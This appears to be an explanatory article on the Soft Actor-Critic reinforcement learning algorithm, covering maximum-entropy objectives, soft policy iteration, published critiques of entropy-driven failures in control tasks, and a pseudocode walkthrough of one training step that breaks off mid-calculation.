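# Soft Actor-Critic: maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with twin critics, and what manipulated rewards do to it

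## The reinforcement learning ideas that Soft Actor-Critic builds on

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous control, meaning tasks in which a controller sets real-valued quantities, such as the torque of a motor, many times a second. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published it in 2018. SAC trains a neural network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its actions as random as possible. It reuses stored experience instead of discarding it after each round of learning.

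According to Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) in *Soft Actor-Critic*, the need for enormous amounts of data and carefully tuned settings kept earlier algorithms off real machines. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, learns fairly steadily but has to gather fresh experience for each round of updates. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, needs less experience because it reuses old experience. They ran it on more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same settings and called it robust.

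Later tests of DDPG gave mixed results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared four algorithms on simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, DDPG had the highest average return of the four, 5,037. On Hopper, a single leg that falls over easily, it averaged 1,632, with a 95% confidence interval from 607 to 2,370, against 2,715 for PPO. The code mattered as much as the task. Three public implementations of DDPG with the same network size averaged 1,632, 749 and 593 on Hopper. DDPG was especially known for this brittleness, but it was common in the field. Enlarging PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 cut its Hopper score from 2,790 to 61.

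### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot leg has one motor, at the knee. At each time step, the controller reads the joint's angle and speed, which together make up the **state** s, and applies a torque, the **action** a. The leg moves into a new state s′, and the controller receives a number, the **reward** r, which here is the distance the body moved forward during the step. The record (s, a, r, s′) is called a **transition**.

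A **policy**, written π, maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. When the knee is bent and the foot is on the ground, a policy might make torques near 3 newton-metres likely and torques near −3 very unlikely. A deterministic policy is the special case that always gives the same torque in the same state.

One step's reward is a poor guide to a good torque, since a violent kick may carry the body forward now and topple it a moment later. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the **return**, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

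r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The **discount factor** γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. At γ = 0.99, it counts for about 90%, and a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37%.

### The Bellman equation and bootstrapping

The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the leg, it is the discounted distance that the body will cover on average if the motor applies this torque now and the policy sets every later one. Nobody can look this number up, so the algorithm has to estimate it, and nearly all methods do so through a consistency condition known as the Bellman equation:

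Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here a′ is the action the policy picks in the next state, and E is the average over the randomness in the leg's movement and in the policy. The value of acting now equals the reward for this step plus the discounted value of acting at the next step.

Suppose the current estimate for applying 3 newton-metres is 10. The motor applies the torque, the controller receives a reward of 2, and in the new state the policy picks a torque whose current estimate is 12. With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side gives a target of 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, which is 2.8 above the old estimate. Training closes part of this gap. A step of one tenth, for example, moves the estimate from 10 to 10.28. A neural network has no table entry to overwrite, so the algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the squared gap (here 2.8² = 7.84), averaged over a batch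 of transitions.

Of the 12.8 in that target, only 2 is observed reward, and the other 10.8 comes from the network's own estimate for the next state. Building a target partly from one's own estimates is called **bootstrapping**. Its large practical advantage is that the network can learn from a single transition, without waiting until the leg has fallen over to add up the rewards.

The drawback of bootstrapping is that an error in one estimate spreads to others. If the true value of the next state and action was 7 instead of 12, the target is too high by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Once the estimate for s includes that error, the estimate for the state before it becomes too high by 4.05, and the one before that by about 3.6. At γ = 0.99, the same error of 5 is still about 4.5 ten steps back. Each bootstrap also adds a new error. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) gives a simple bound.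 If each bootstrap adds an error of at most ε, a chain of D bootstraps ends with an error of at most Dε. Discounting caps the total at ε/(1 − γ) however long the chain, which is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99.

*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) analyses targets that add up h real rewards before bootstrapping, which shortens the chain and lowers the factor to 1/(1 − γʰ), or about 20 for five-step targets at γ = 0.99. Standard SAC bootstraps after every step. These figures are worst cases, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. The errors stop cancelling when the policy keeps selecting actions whose values the network overestimates, so SAC trains two value networks where DDPG trains one.

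Errors also spread between similar states, because the network uses the same weights to estimate their values. Two successive states of the leg, a fraction of a second apart, are almost identical inputs, so an update that raises the estimate for one raises the other as well. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes the feedback loop that can follow in networks with a fixed list of actions. A positive reward raises the value of an action in state s, and the value of the same action in the similar state s′ rises with it. The target for s contains the value at s′, so the target rises too. In the extreme case, where the two estimates move together exactly, the update becomes x ← 2 + 0.9x for the leg's reward of 2, and x climbs to 20, as if the reward for one step repeated forever. Real networks separate states better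 than this, but SAC's value network also takes the torque as an input, so its updates can carry over to neighbouring torques as well as neighbouring states.

### The actor and the critic

If the controller had only a few torques to choose from, it could compute Q for each and take the highest. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for video games with between 4 and 18 actions, using a method now known as the Deep Q-Network (DQN). But a torque can take any value in a range, and finding the best one would mean solving an optimisation problem at every time step. Dividing the range into a few settings does not scale either. Lillicrap and colleagues pointed out that an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations.

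Actor-critic algorithms train a second network to choose actions. The **actor** is the policy, which takes a state and returns an action or a distribution over actions. The **critic**, or Q-network, takes a state and an action and returns an estimate of Q. The critic learns from Bellman targets as above, and the actor learns from the critic. Because the critic is a smooth function of the torque, the algorithm can compute its slope. If slightly more torque would raise the estimated value in this state, the update shifts the actor's weights towards producing more torque. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations*, a 2026 paper that applies DDPG to physical systems, describes the same use of the critic to move the actor towards actions of higher estimated value.

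In DDPG and SAC, the reward appears in the critic's target but not in the actor's update. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, so an action the critic overrates becomes more likely until new data corrects the critic.

DDPG's actor is deterministic, so DDPG adds random noise to the torque during training to make the leg sometimes try something new. SAC instead uses an actor that outputs a probability distribution over torques, and trains it with an objective that rewards randomness.

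### Learning from old data

An **on-policy** algorithm learns from data produced by its current policy or one very close to it. PPO runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, makes several passes over the resulting batch, and then collects another. During those passes it computes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that gathered the data, and it removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Once the policy has changed too much, the batch is of little further use. The first SAC paper says that methods like PPO need new samples for each gradient step, which is an overstatement because PPO takes several steps on each batch. The follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), says "(nearly) every update" instead. On-policy learning still needs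 a lot of data, because harder tasks require more updates and more samples per update.

An **off-policy** algorithm can learn from data that earlier versions of the policy gathered. The Bellman equation makes this possible. A stored transition records what the leg did when the motor applied 3 newton-metres in a certain position, and that result is the same whichever policy chose the torque. Only the next action a′ in the target depends on the policy, and the algorithm samples a new a′ from the current actor each time it uses the transition.

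The store of transitions is the **replay buffer**. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits the idea to work by Lin in 1992, and DQN made it standard. After each step the algorithm adds the new transition to the buffer, dropping the oldest one if the buffer is full, and then draws a random batch to train on. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for this:

- Each transition serves in many updates. With one batch of 32 per new transition, a full buffer uses each transition 32 times on average before dropping it.
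- Successive steps resemble one another closely, and random draws break up that correlation.
- The batch mixes the behaviour of many past policies. Without the mixing, a policy that currently favours moving left would train almost entirely on what happens on the left, and a sudden switch of preference would change the training data just as suddenly.

A buffer does nothing about another source of instability, which is that the critic's targets move whenever the critic does. In the worked example, raising the estimate for s from 10 to 10.28 may also lift the 12 at the next state, and the target of 12.8 retreats upwards. The usual remedy is a **target network**, a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the next-state value in place of the critic itself. Lillicrap and colleagues update the copy's weights θ′ from the critic's weights θ after every training step:

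θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′

SAC uses τ = 0.005, so the target network would need about 138 updates to close half the distance to a fixed critic. This delay slows learning somewhat, because improved value estimates for later states take longer to reach earlier ones. However, DDPG did very poorly on many tasks without a target network, so its designers considered the slower learning well worth accepting. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, the 2018 paper that introduced DDPG's successor TD3, likewise found that target networks limit the build-up of errors. They delay errors more than they correct them, so an error that persists in the critic eventually reaches the target network.

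### Where SAC came from

DDPG already had the actor, the critic, the buffer and the target networks. SAC's additions came from a separate line of work on maximum entropy, where entropy measures how random a distribution is. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to infer what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh cared about from over 100,000 miles of their recorded routes. Many explanations fit such data, and they chose the one that assumed least beyond it, in which routes of equal reward are equally likely and better routes are exponentially more likely. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, applied the idea to control with soft Q-learning, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its estimated value. Sampling torques from such a distribution is intractable,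 so they trained a separate network to approximate the samples, and the method's convergence depended on how good the approximation was. The first SAC paper removed that dependence. Its critic estimates the value of the policy the actor follows, and the actor then moves towards the exponential form as closely as a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, allows. The second paper, from December 2018, dropped an extra value network that had proved unnecessary and added a way to tune the weight on randomness automatically.

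## The objective: reward plus entropy

SAC searches for the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards plus a bonus for randomness at every step:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The **entropy** H(π(·|s)) is the average of −log π(a|s) over the actions the policy picks in state s. With natural logarithms, a policy that chooses evenly among three torques has an entropy of log 3, about 1.10, and a policy that always applies the same torque has an entropy of 0. The **temperature** α converts entropy into units of reward. At α = 0.5, choosing evenly among three torques adds about 0.55 to the reward per step. At α = 0, the objective is the ordinary one, with no entropy bonus.

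When torques are continuous, π(a|s) is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the entropy can be negative. A policy that spreads its actions evenly over the range from −1 to 1 has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69. If it uses only the range from −0.1 to 0.1, the entropy is log 0.2, about −1.61, and it falls without limit as the range shrinks to a point. The objective therefore penalizes precise actions, and the strongest criticism of SAC starts from this penalty.

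Haarnoja and colleagues give two main reasons for rewarding randomness. First, the policy explores more widely while still dropping clearly unpromising actions. Second, when several actions look equally good, the policy keeps using all of them instead of settling on one early.

### Soft values

Adding entropy to the objective changes what the critic has to estimate. The **soft value** of a state, V(s), is the expected future reward plus the weighted entropy of the policy's choices from that state on. The soft Q-value does the same for a state and an action:

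V(s) = E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) ], with a drawn from the policy

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind Your Entropy* that the soft Q-value counts rewards from the current step but entropy only from the next step. Q(s, a) takes the current action as given, so that action has no randomness to reward. The entropy of the current choice enters through V(s), and again when the actor updates.

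The worked example for the robot leg had a target of 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. Now suppose α = 0.2 and the policy's density at the next torque is 0.05, so −log π is about 3.0. The soft target is 2 + 0.9 × (12 + 0.2 × 3.0) = 13.34. The extra 0.54 comes from the entropy term and doesn't depend on how far the body moved.

Over a long horizon, the entropy bonus can outgrow the reward. With A available actions and rewards between 0 and 1, soft values can reach (1 + α log A)/(1 − γ). *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) uses this bound in its analysis. For 18 actions, α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 389, of which reward can contribute at most 100.

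### The best policy for given values

If the soft Q-values in a state are known and the policy can take any form, the best policy makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). This is a Boltzmann distribution, and a policy of this form is called a **Boltzmann policy**.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let Z be the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/α) over all actions (an integral if actions are continuous), and let p be the Boltzmann policy, so that p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/α)/Z. Then Q(s, a) = α log p(a) + α log Z, and substituting this into the soft value gives

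E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) ] = α log Z − α KL(π ‖ p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π − log p over actions drawn from π. It is zero when π and p are the same and positive otherwise. The soft value is therefore highest, at α log Z, when π equals p, and for any other policy it is lower by α times that policy's divergence from p.

Take three actions with values 1.0, 0.9 and 0. The probabilities under the Boltzmann policy are:

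| Value of the action | α = 10 | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.00003 |

At α = 1, the Boltzmann policy has a soft value of 1.82, compared with 1.73 for choosing evenly among the three actions and 1.00 for always taking the best one. At α = 0.1, the Boltzmann policy gets 1.03, but always taking the best action now beats choosing evenly, 1.00 to 0.74. At a low temperature, the Boltzmann policy still chooses both good actions but almost never the bad one. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, likewise notes that a clearly better action can outweigh the entropy term.

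The quantity α log Z behaves like a softened maximum. With n actions, it lies between the highest value and that value plus α log n, so it approaches the true maximum as α goes to zero. *Will it Blend?* (2018) proves a related result for policies penalized for departing from a reference policy. In that setting, the softened maximum equals the best achievable value, and only the Boltzmann policy achieves it.

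### Reward scale sets the randomness

Multiplying every reward by ten while keeping α fixed gives the same optimal policy as keeping the original rewards and dividing the temperature α by ten. With discounting omitted, the objective becomes 10 Σ r + α Σ H, which equals 10 (Σ r + (α/10) Σ H), and the factor of ten in front does not change which policy is best. In the example, values of 10, 9 and 0 at α = 1 give the same probabilities (0.73, 0.27 and almost 0) as values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 at α = 0.1.

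In ordinary reinforcement learning, measuring the leg's rewards in centimetres instead of metres multiplies them by a hundred but doesn't change the best policy, although their size may still affect how well a network trains. Under SAC's objective, the same change makes the best policy far more deterministic. Haarnoja and colleagues called this a source of brittleness, because a badly chosen temperature α can degrade performance drastically, and they addressed it by tuning α automatically.

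### Soft policy iteration

The Boltzmann formula gives the best policy for a fixed set of soft values, but those values depend on the policy. Soft policy iteration therefore alternates between computing the soft values of the current policy and using them to improve the policy. Haarnoja and colleagues prove in three parts that this process converges to the best policy in a chosen family.

In the evaluation step, the policy stays fixed. The algorithm starts from any table of Q-values and replaces each entry with r + γV(s′), using the current table to compute V. By the evaluation lemma, repeating this update converges to the policy's true soft Q-values. This works because the policy's entropy in each state is fixed during this step, so it can be added to the reward, leaving ordinary policy evaluation. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, they differ by at most γd after one update,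 because the rewards and entropies cancel in the difference and only the discounted next values remain. Bista states this as the contraction property of the soft Bellman update, which also ensures that the updates can converge to only one table. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 69 updates to halve the largest error.

In the improvement step, the values stay fixed and the policy moves. If any policy were allowed, the algorithm would switch to the Boltzmann policy. Usually the choice is restricted to a convenient family Π, such as Gaussians, and the algorithm picks the member closest to the Boltzmann policy:

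π_new = the policy π′ in Π that minimises KL( π′ ‖ exp(Q_old/α)/Z )

This choice is called a KL projection. It does not require computing Z, which is intractable for most critics, because Z is the same for every candidate π′ in a given state and so does not affect which one is closest.

The improvement lemma states that the new policy's soft Q-values are at least as high as the old policy's, for every state and action. The old policy belongs to Π, so the closest member of Π is at least as close as the old policy was. By the algebra above, a smaller divergence means a higher value of E[Q_old − α log π], and therefore

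E[ Q_old(s, a) − α log π_new(a|s) ] ≥ V_old(s), with a drawn from π_new

Using the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is at least as good as using the old policy throughout. The same inequality applies at the next state, so using the new policy for two steps is at least as good as using it for one. Repeating the argument at every later step replaces the old policy entirely, so the new policy's soft Q-values are at least as high as the old policy's for every state and action.

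Convergence follows from the two lemmas. Each round leaves the soft Q-values equal or higher, and rewards and entropies have upper limits, so the values converge. At that point no policy in Π scores better against the final values in any state, and the step-by-step replacement argument then shows that no policy in Π has higher soft values overall. *The Point to Which Soft Actor-Critic Converges* (Ma, 2023) proves for finite actions that SAC and its predecessor soft Q-learning reach the same solution in the limit, although soft Q-learning estimates the best policy's values directly.

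### What changes with neural networks

The lemmas and the theorem assume a finite number of actions, A. Entropy then lies between 0 and log A, and the entropy-adjusted reward is bounded. Continuous actions, such as torques, break this assumption. The entropy of a continuous policy has no lower bound, so its soft values can fall towards minus infinity as the policy becomes more precise. Excluding such policies, for instance by setting a minimum width for the Gaussian, restores the bounds.

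The second assumption, an exact table, is harder to restore. The proof updates every state separately, runs evaluation to convergence and finds the exact projection. SAC instead takes single gradient steps on random batches. Because the same weights serve every state, a step that improves the policy in one state may worsen it in another, so the guarantee that values never fall no longer holds. *Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized MDPs with Neural Network Approximation* (2022) reports that its authors knew of no convergence proof for any policy gradient method with continuous states, continuous actions and neural networks. The paper studies entropy-regularised problems with a one-hidden-layer network in the mean-field regime, an idealisation of very wide networks.

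Entropy also adds a difficulty that does not arise with an exact table, which has a separately computed value for each action. A more random policy proposes a wider range of actions, so the critic has to estimate values for actions that rarely appear in the replay buffer. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this on a small artificial problem where the buffer covers only part of the action range and omits one of the high-reward regions. High entropy made training bootstrap more often on the missing actions, where the critic's estimates had no data behind them.

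The theory, then, explains why each of SAC's updates points in a sensible direction. Whether the full algorithm works is an empirical matter.

### The 2018 ablations

The first SAC paper compared SAC with a deterministic variant on Humanoid, a simulated human body with 21 controlled joints. The team trained each five times, with different random seeds. The SAC runs performed similarly, while the deterministic runs varied widely. The team concluded that learning a random policy with entropy maximisation can drastically stabilise training.

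The comparison supports that conclusion only for SAC's entropy objective and learned exploration noise taken together. The deterministic variant had no entropy in its objective, but it also explored with fixed noise, whereas SAC learns how much noise to use in each state. Five runs on one task cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Because the deterministic variant also had two critics, the runs do show that two critics alone were not enough to make DDPG-style training consistent on Humanoid.

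The team also varied the reward scale on Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motors. With small rewards, the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to make use of the reward. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions because it explored too little. Intermediate scales gave faster learning and better final results. These results fit the inverse relation between reward scale and temperature. The team multiplied the rewards by 5 on Ant and three other robots, by 10 on the 21-joint Humanoid and by 20 on a second version of Humanoid, and reported that the reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning for each task.

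A more recent ablation in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no benefit from entropy. With α fixed at zero from the start, SAC averaged 211.9 on a task in which a robotic finger turns an object and 24.7 on a hopping task, against 211.3 and 22.3 for standard SAC. Switching entropy on after 100,000 decisions lowered the averages to 169.6 and 10.6. However, SAC barely learned to hop with or without entropy. TD-MPC2, a planning algorithm in the same experiments, averaged 694.9 on the finger task and 97.2 on hopping. These results show that entropy did not help SAC on two tasks it handled badly, but they do not show that entropy is useless where SAC does well.

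### When entropy misleads the policy

A policy can receive the entropy bonus without making progress on its task. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) demonstrates this with a row of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, and an episode finishes when it reaches the right end. Each step before the end gives a reward of −0.05. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1, and only those of 0.8 or more move the agent right. A uniform policy has an entropy of 0.69, so at α = 0.2 it receives a bonus of about 0.14 per step. Wandering therefore gives a net reward of about +0.09 per step, which stops when the agent reaches the goal. SAC with this fixed temperature made almost no progress over nine seeds. With automatic temperature tuning, it eventually succeeded every time, but took longer than variants without the bonus in the critic.

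The same thing happened on a two-legged walking robot. After a million training steps, the robot had learned to do the splits and stay there until the time limit, collecting the entropy bonus without falling over. The bonus had largely decayed by 1.2 million steps, but at 2 million the policy had still not fully unlearned this behavior.

Those failures depend on episodes that can end. When Yu and colleagues changed their five-position task so that episodes never ended and entropy was available everywhere, SAC did as well as the alternatives. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a problem that remains even when every route has the same length.

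In their toy example, the agent makes two choices, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first choice leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad state. In the good state, a second choice between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of +1, and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every choice earns −1. The best plan is to go to the good state and then choose a number between −0.1 and 0.1.

With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the soft values favour the bad state instead. In the good state, the best soft policy almost always stays inside the narrow range, so its expected reward is close to 1. Its entropy is log 0.2, or −1.61, so the soft value is −0.61. In the bad state, the action doesn't affect the reward, so the policy can act completely at random, and its entropy of 0.69 raises the soft value from −1 to −0.31. After discounting, the initial action has a soft Q-value of −0.603 if it leads to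 the good state and −0.304 if it leads to the bad one.

SAC's policy settled in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state, while PPO, run without an entropy bonus, learned the correct choice. The restriction to Gaussians seems to make SAC's error worse. An exact Boltzmann policy for these two values would choose the bad state about 57% of the time, but the learned policy, which had a single peak, reached it in almost every run.

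#### The entropy bifurcation extension

Zhang and colleagues generalise the toy example into a method for corrupting any task with continuous actions. They pick a state s and insert a new state between s and each state that can follow it. At each inserted state, actions in one of two intervals lead to the original next state, and actions in the other end the episode with a fixed reward. They call the altered task an entropy bifurcation extension, because the path splits at each inserted state.

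The designer can choose the widths of the two intervals and the reward for ending. If w₁ and w₂ are the widths, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of carrying on and of ending, the soft value of an inserted state is

α log( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) )

The soft value is lower when only a narrow interval of actions continues the episode, because the policy has to choose its action precisely. At α = 1, a width of 0.05 subtracts about 3.0, so a next state worth 2 gives a soft value of about −1 if ending the episode carries a large penalty. A wide interval of actions that end the episode raises the soft value if the reward for ending is tolerable.

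The proof then works backwards from the policy the designer wants to produce. For a Boltzmann policy to equal a target distribution π at state s, the soft Q-values there must be α log π(a|s) plus a constant. The constant can be the original soft value of s, which leaves earlier states unaffected. Since the widths and rewards can give the inserted states any soft values, the designer can make the soft-optimal policy at s follow any distribution. A suitable reward for continuing preserves the ordinary optimal policy. Applying the construction at every state produces a task whose soft-optimal policy is as bad as the worst policy in the original task, while the true optimum is as good as before.

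Better exploration or more training data would not help, because soft policy iteration converges to the bad policy. The theorem proves that the loss can be arbitrarily large on tasks built to defeat the objective. It does not show that ordinary control problems have this structure.

#### The control experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on six ordinary simulated tasks, with five seeds each. SAC did worse than PPO on three that demand precise control: keeping a fast vehicle on a path, flying a quadrotor by setting its four rotor speeds, and walking with a small four-legged robot. SAC learned quickly in a simplified quadrotor task where it controlled only thrust and pitch, but it always failed when it had to control all four rotors, while PPO succeeded.

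To test whether entropy was responsible, they trained another critic on the same stored data without the entropy term. In one state, where the vehicle was about to leave its path, the soft critic gave high values to a broad region of actions, and the policy chose one that steered the vehicle further off. The plain critic gave its highest values to a small region of actions that steered back towards the path. PPO, trained separately, also steered back and braked. In the quadrotor task, the soft critic similarly favoured too little thrust to keep the quadrotor in the air.

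They then built a modified algorithm, SAC-AdaEnt, which trains both kinds of critic. At each state it samples several actions and compares the two critics' estimates for them. If the patterns differ too much, the actor learns from the plain critic instead of the soft one. Average returns, with standard deviations, were as follows:

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
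| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

This is better evidence about entropy than the comparison with PPO, which differs from SAC in many other ways, including how it collects data. On the quadrotor, SAC-AdaEnt roughly halved the shortfall and cut the variation between runs by a factor of five. It also did better on the vehicle, but the spread was so large that the ranges overlap heavily. Automatic tuning helped on the vehicle and hurt on the quadrotor, which is not surprising, since it sets one temperature for all states while the need for precision varies from state to state. Soft Q-learning had the same problem on the quadrotor, where the same modification raised its score from −6,083 to −4,500. Zhang and colleagues do not offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing two critics across the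 whole range of actions becomes unrealistic when there are many motors.

### What a defender of the objective can answer

Entropy also helped in the same set of experiments. At one point in training on Hopper, the soft critic assigned higher values to leaning far forward, while the plain critic assigned higher values to safer poses. Leaning forward was risky but led to faster hopping later. In another task, the agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. SAC found the way around, but PPO's policy moved to the front of the wall, where it was closest to the goal, and then grew less and less random until it could no longer discover the route. Zhang and colleagues attribute both the successes and the failures to the same distortion of values.

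The outcome also depends heavily on the temperature α. In the toy example, the good state is worth about 1 − 1.61α and the bad state −1 + 0.69α, so the soft values prefer the bad state only if α exceeds about 0.87. At α = 0.2, the setting in the control experiments, SAC should choose correctly. Zhang and colleagues anticipate this objection and show that, for any α, the rewards can be adjusted so that the soft values prefer the bad state again. For α = 0.2, raising the bad state's reward from −1 to anything between about 0.54 and 1 is enough. However, choosing the bad state then loses less than 0.46 in reward, compared with 2 in the original example.

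This is an instance of a general limit. Zhan and colleagues show that another policy's return can exceed the soft-optimal policy's by at most α times the difference in their total entropy. This limit is small for a single decision but can be large for a task with many steps, such as flying a quadrotor. If the higher-return policy's entropy is 2.3 lower at every step, the discounted difference adds up to about 230 at γ = 0.99, so at α = 0.2 the soft-optimal policy could give up as much as 46 units of return. Lowering α reduces this potential loss, but Yu and colleagues warn that starting with a small α impairs exploration.

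SAC can also fail for reasons unrelated to its objective. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) traced standard SAC's poor performance when thousands of simulated legged robots train in parallel to three causes: unsuitable early exploration due to an unbounded action range, wrong critic targets when an episode hit its time limit, and slow propagation of rewards. The repaired algorithm kept the entropy objective. *FlashSAC* (2026), another variant for robots with many joints, found that a single target for randomness worked across its tasks without individual tuning. Neither paper tested the vehicle or quadrotor tasks, so they do not refute the explanation based on entropy, but they are a reason not to assume it whenever PPO beats SAC.

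Standard benchmarks also give SAC's defenders some support. In comparisons by Zhan and colleagues, SAC averaged 9,336 over five runs on Humanoid, against 6,869 for PPO and 5,632 for TD3, which has two critics but no entropy term. SAC also led on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and narrowly on Ant. On Hopper it scored 2,483, behind PPO at 2,647 and TD3 at 3,569. Since a humanoid falls over easily, SAC's Humanoid score shows that the maximum-entropy objective can work on a task that demands balance.

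SAC uses entropy in both the actor's update and the critic's target, and the traps depend on the critic. The most promising reply to the criticism is to accept part of it and remove entropy only from the critic's target. Yu and colleagues did this in a variant they call SACLite. It did much better than SAC on two of four robot-arm tasks and on three of eight tasks from another collection, and about the same on Hopper, Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Asad and colleagues made the same change to a version of SAC for discrete actions and found large gains across 20 Atari games. They also proved that, with exact tables, a family of related algorithms converges when the actor and the critic use different amounts of entropy.

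In the toy example, this change reverses the preference. Without the entropy term, the first choice is worth about 0.99 if it leads to the good state and −0.99 if it leads to the bad one, so even at α = 1 a Boltzmann policy would choose the good state about 88% of the time. Some distortion remains because the actor still acts randomly, and its mistakes lower the plain value of any state that requires precision. The algorithm also no longer maximises the objective at the start of this section, because it doesn't steer towards states where it can act randomly later.

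Zhan and colleagues keep future entropy in the objective but estimate it with a separate critic, so that changes in α no longer disturb the reward estimates. They also replace the target for randomness at each step with a budget for the whole run. Adding these changes to a stronger algorithm derived from SAC raised the average score on Humanoid from 10,829 to 12,542. They set a much stricter entropy budget on Humanoid and Walker2d than on the other tasks, because overly random actions make those robots fall.

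## One training step, from stored transition to updated networks

SAC approximates soft policy iteration with gradient steps on random batches of stored transitions. It keeps five neural networks: the actor, two critics and a target network for each critic. Training also adjusts a single number, the temperature α. Haarnoja and colleagues published this form in December 2018, and OpenAI's teaching guide *Spinning Up* presents it as the modern version.

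In the pseudocode below, Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ are the target networks, and H̄ is the average entropy that the policy should keep. The flag d is 1 if the episode ended with this transition and 0 otherwise.

```
initialise actor π, critics Q₁ and Q₂, temperature α, empty buffer D
copy the critics into the target networks: Q̄₁ ← Q₁, Q̄₂ ← Q₂

repeat:
    sample a from π(·|s), apply it, observe r, s′ and d
    add (s, a, r, s′, d) to D

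    draw a batch of transitions from D
    for each transition in the batch:
        sample a′ from π(·|s′)
        y = r + γ(1 − d)[ min(Q̄₁(s′,a′), Q̄₂(s′,a′)) − α log π(a′|s′) ]
        sample ã from π(·|s)

    critics:      reduce the mean of (Qᵢ(s,a) − y)², for i = 1 and 2
    actor:        reduce the mean of α log π(ã|s) − min(Q₁(s,ã), Q₂(s,ã))
    temperature:  reduce the mean of −α( log π(ã|s) + H̄ )
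    targets:      Q̄ᵢ ← τQᵢ + (1 − τ)Q̄ᵢ, for i = 1 and 2
```

"Reduce" means one gradient step. As in DDPG, the reward r enters only through the critics' target y.

### Acting and storing

The actor turns the robot leg's state into a distribution over torques, the algorithm samples a torque, and the motor applies it. The policy's own randomness provides the exploration. In tests for the January 2018 paper, Haarnoja and colleagues found that this worked better than adding external noise, as DDPG does.

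The buffer stores the reward exactly as the controller received it. Each time training draws the transition, it recomputes the rest of the target using the networks as they are at that moment.

At the start of training the buffer is empty and the actor is untrained, so the *Spinning Up* code picks torques uniformly at random for the first 10,000 steps and makes no updates during the first 1,000. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) instead fills the buffer with a set number of warm-up transitions from the actor's policy.

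Because SAC learns off-policy, acting and learning do not have to alternate one for one. The *Spinning Up* code takes 50 environment steps and then makes 50 updates. When Haarnoja and colleagues trained a real four-legged robot, the policy ran on the robot's onboard computer while a workstation updated the networks in parallel. The workstation periodically downloaded new data from the robot and sent it a new policy.

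### Updating the critics

For a transition that did not end the episode, the target is

y = r + γ[ min(Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

SAC takes the smaller of the two estimates to counteract overestimation.

Suppose the leg received a reward of 1, and the two target networks value the next state and action at 10.0 and 9.4. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.2 and log π = −1.2, the calculation goes as follows:

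1. The smaller estimate is 9.4.
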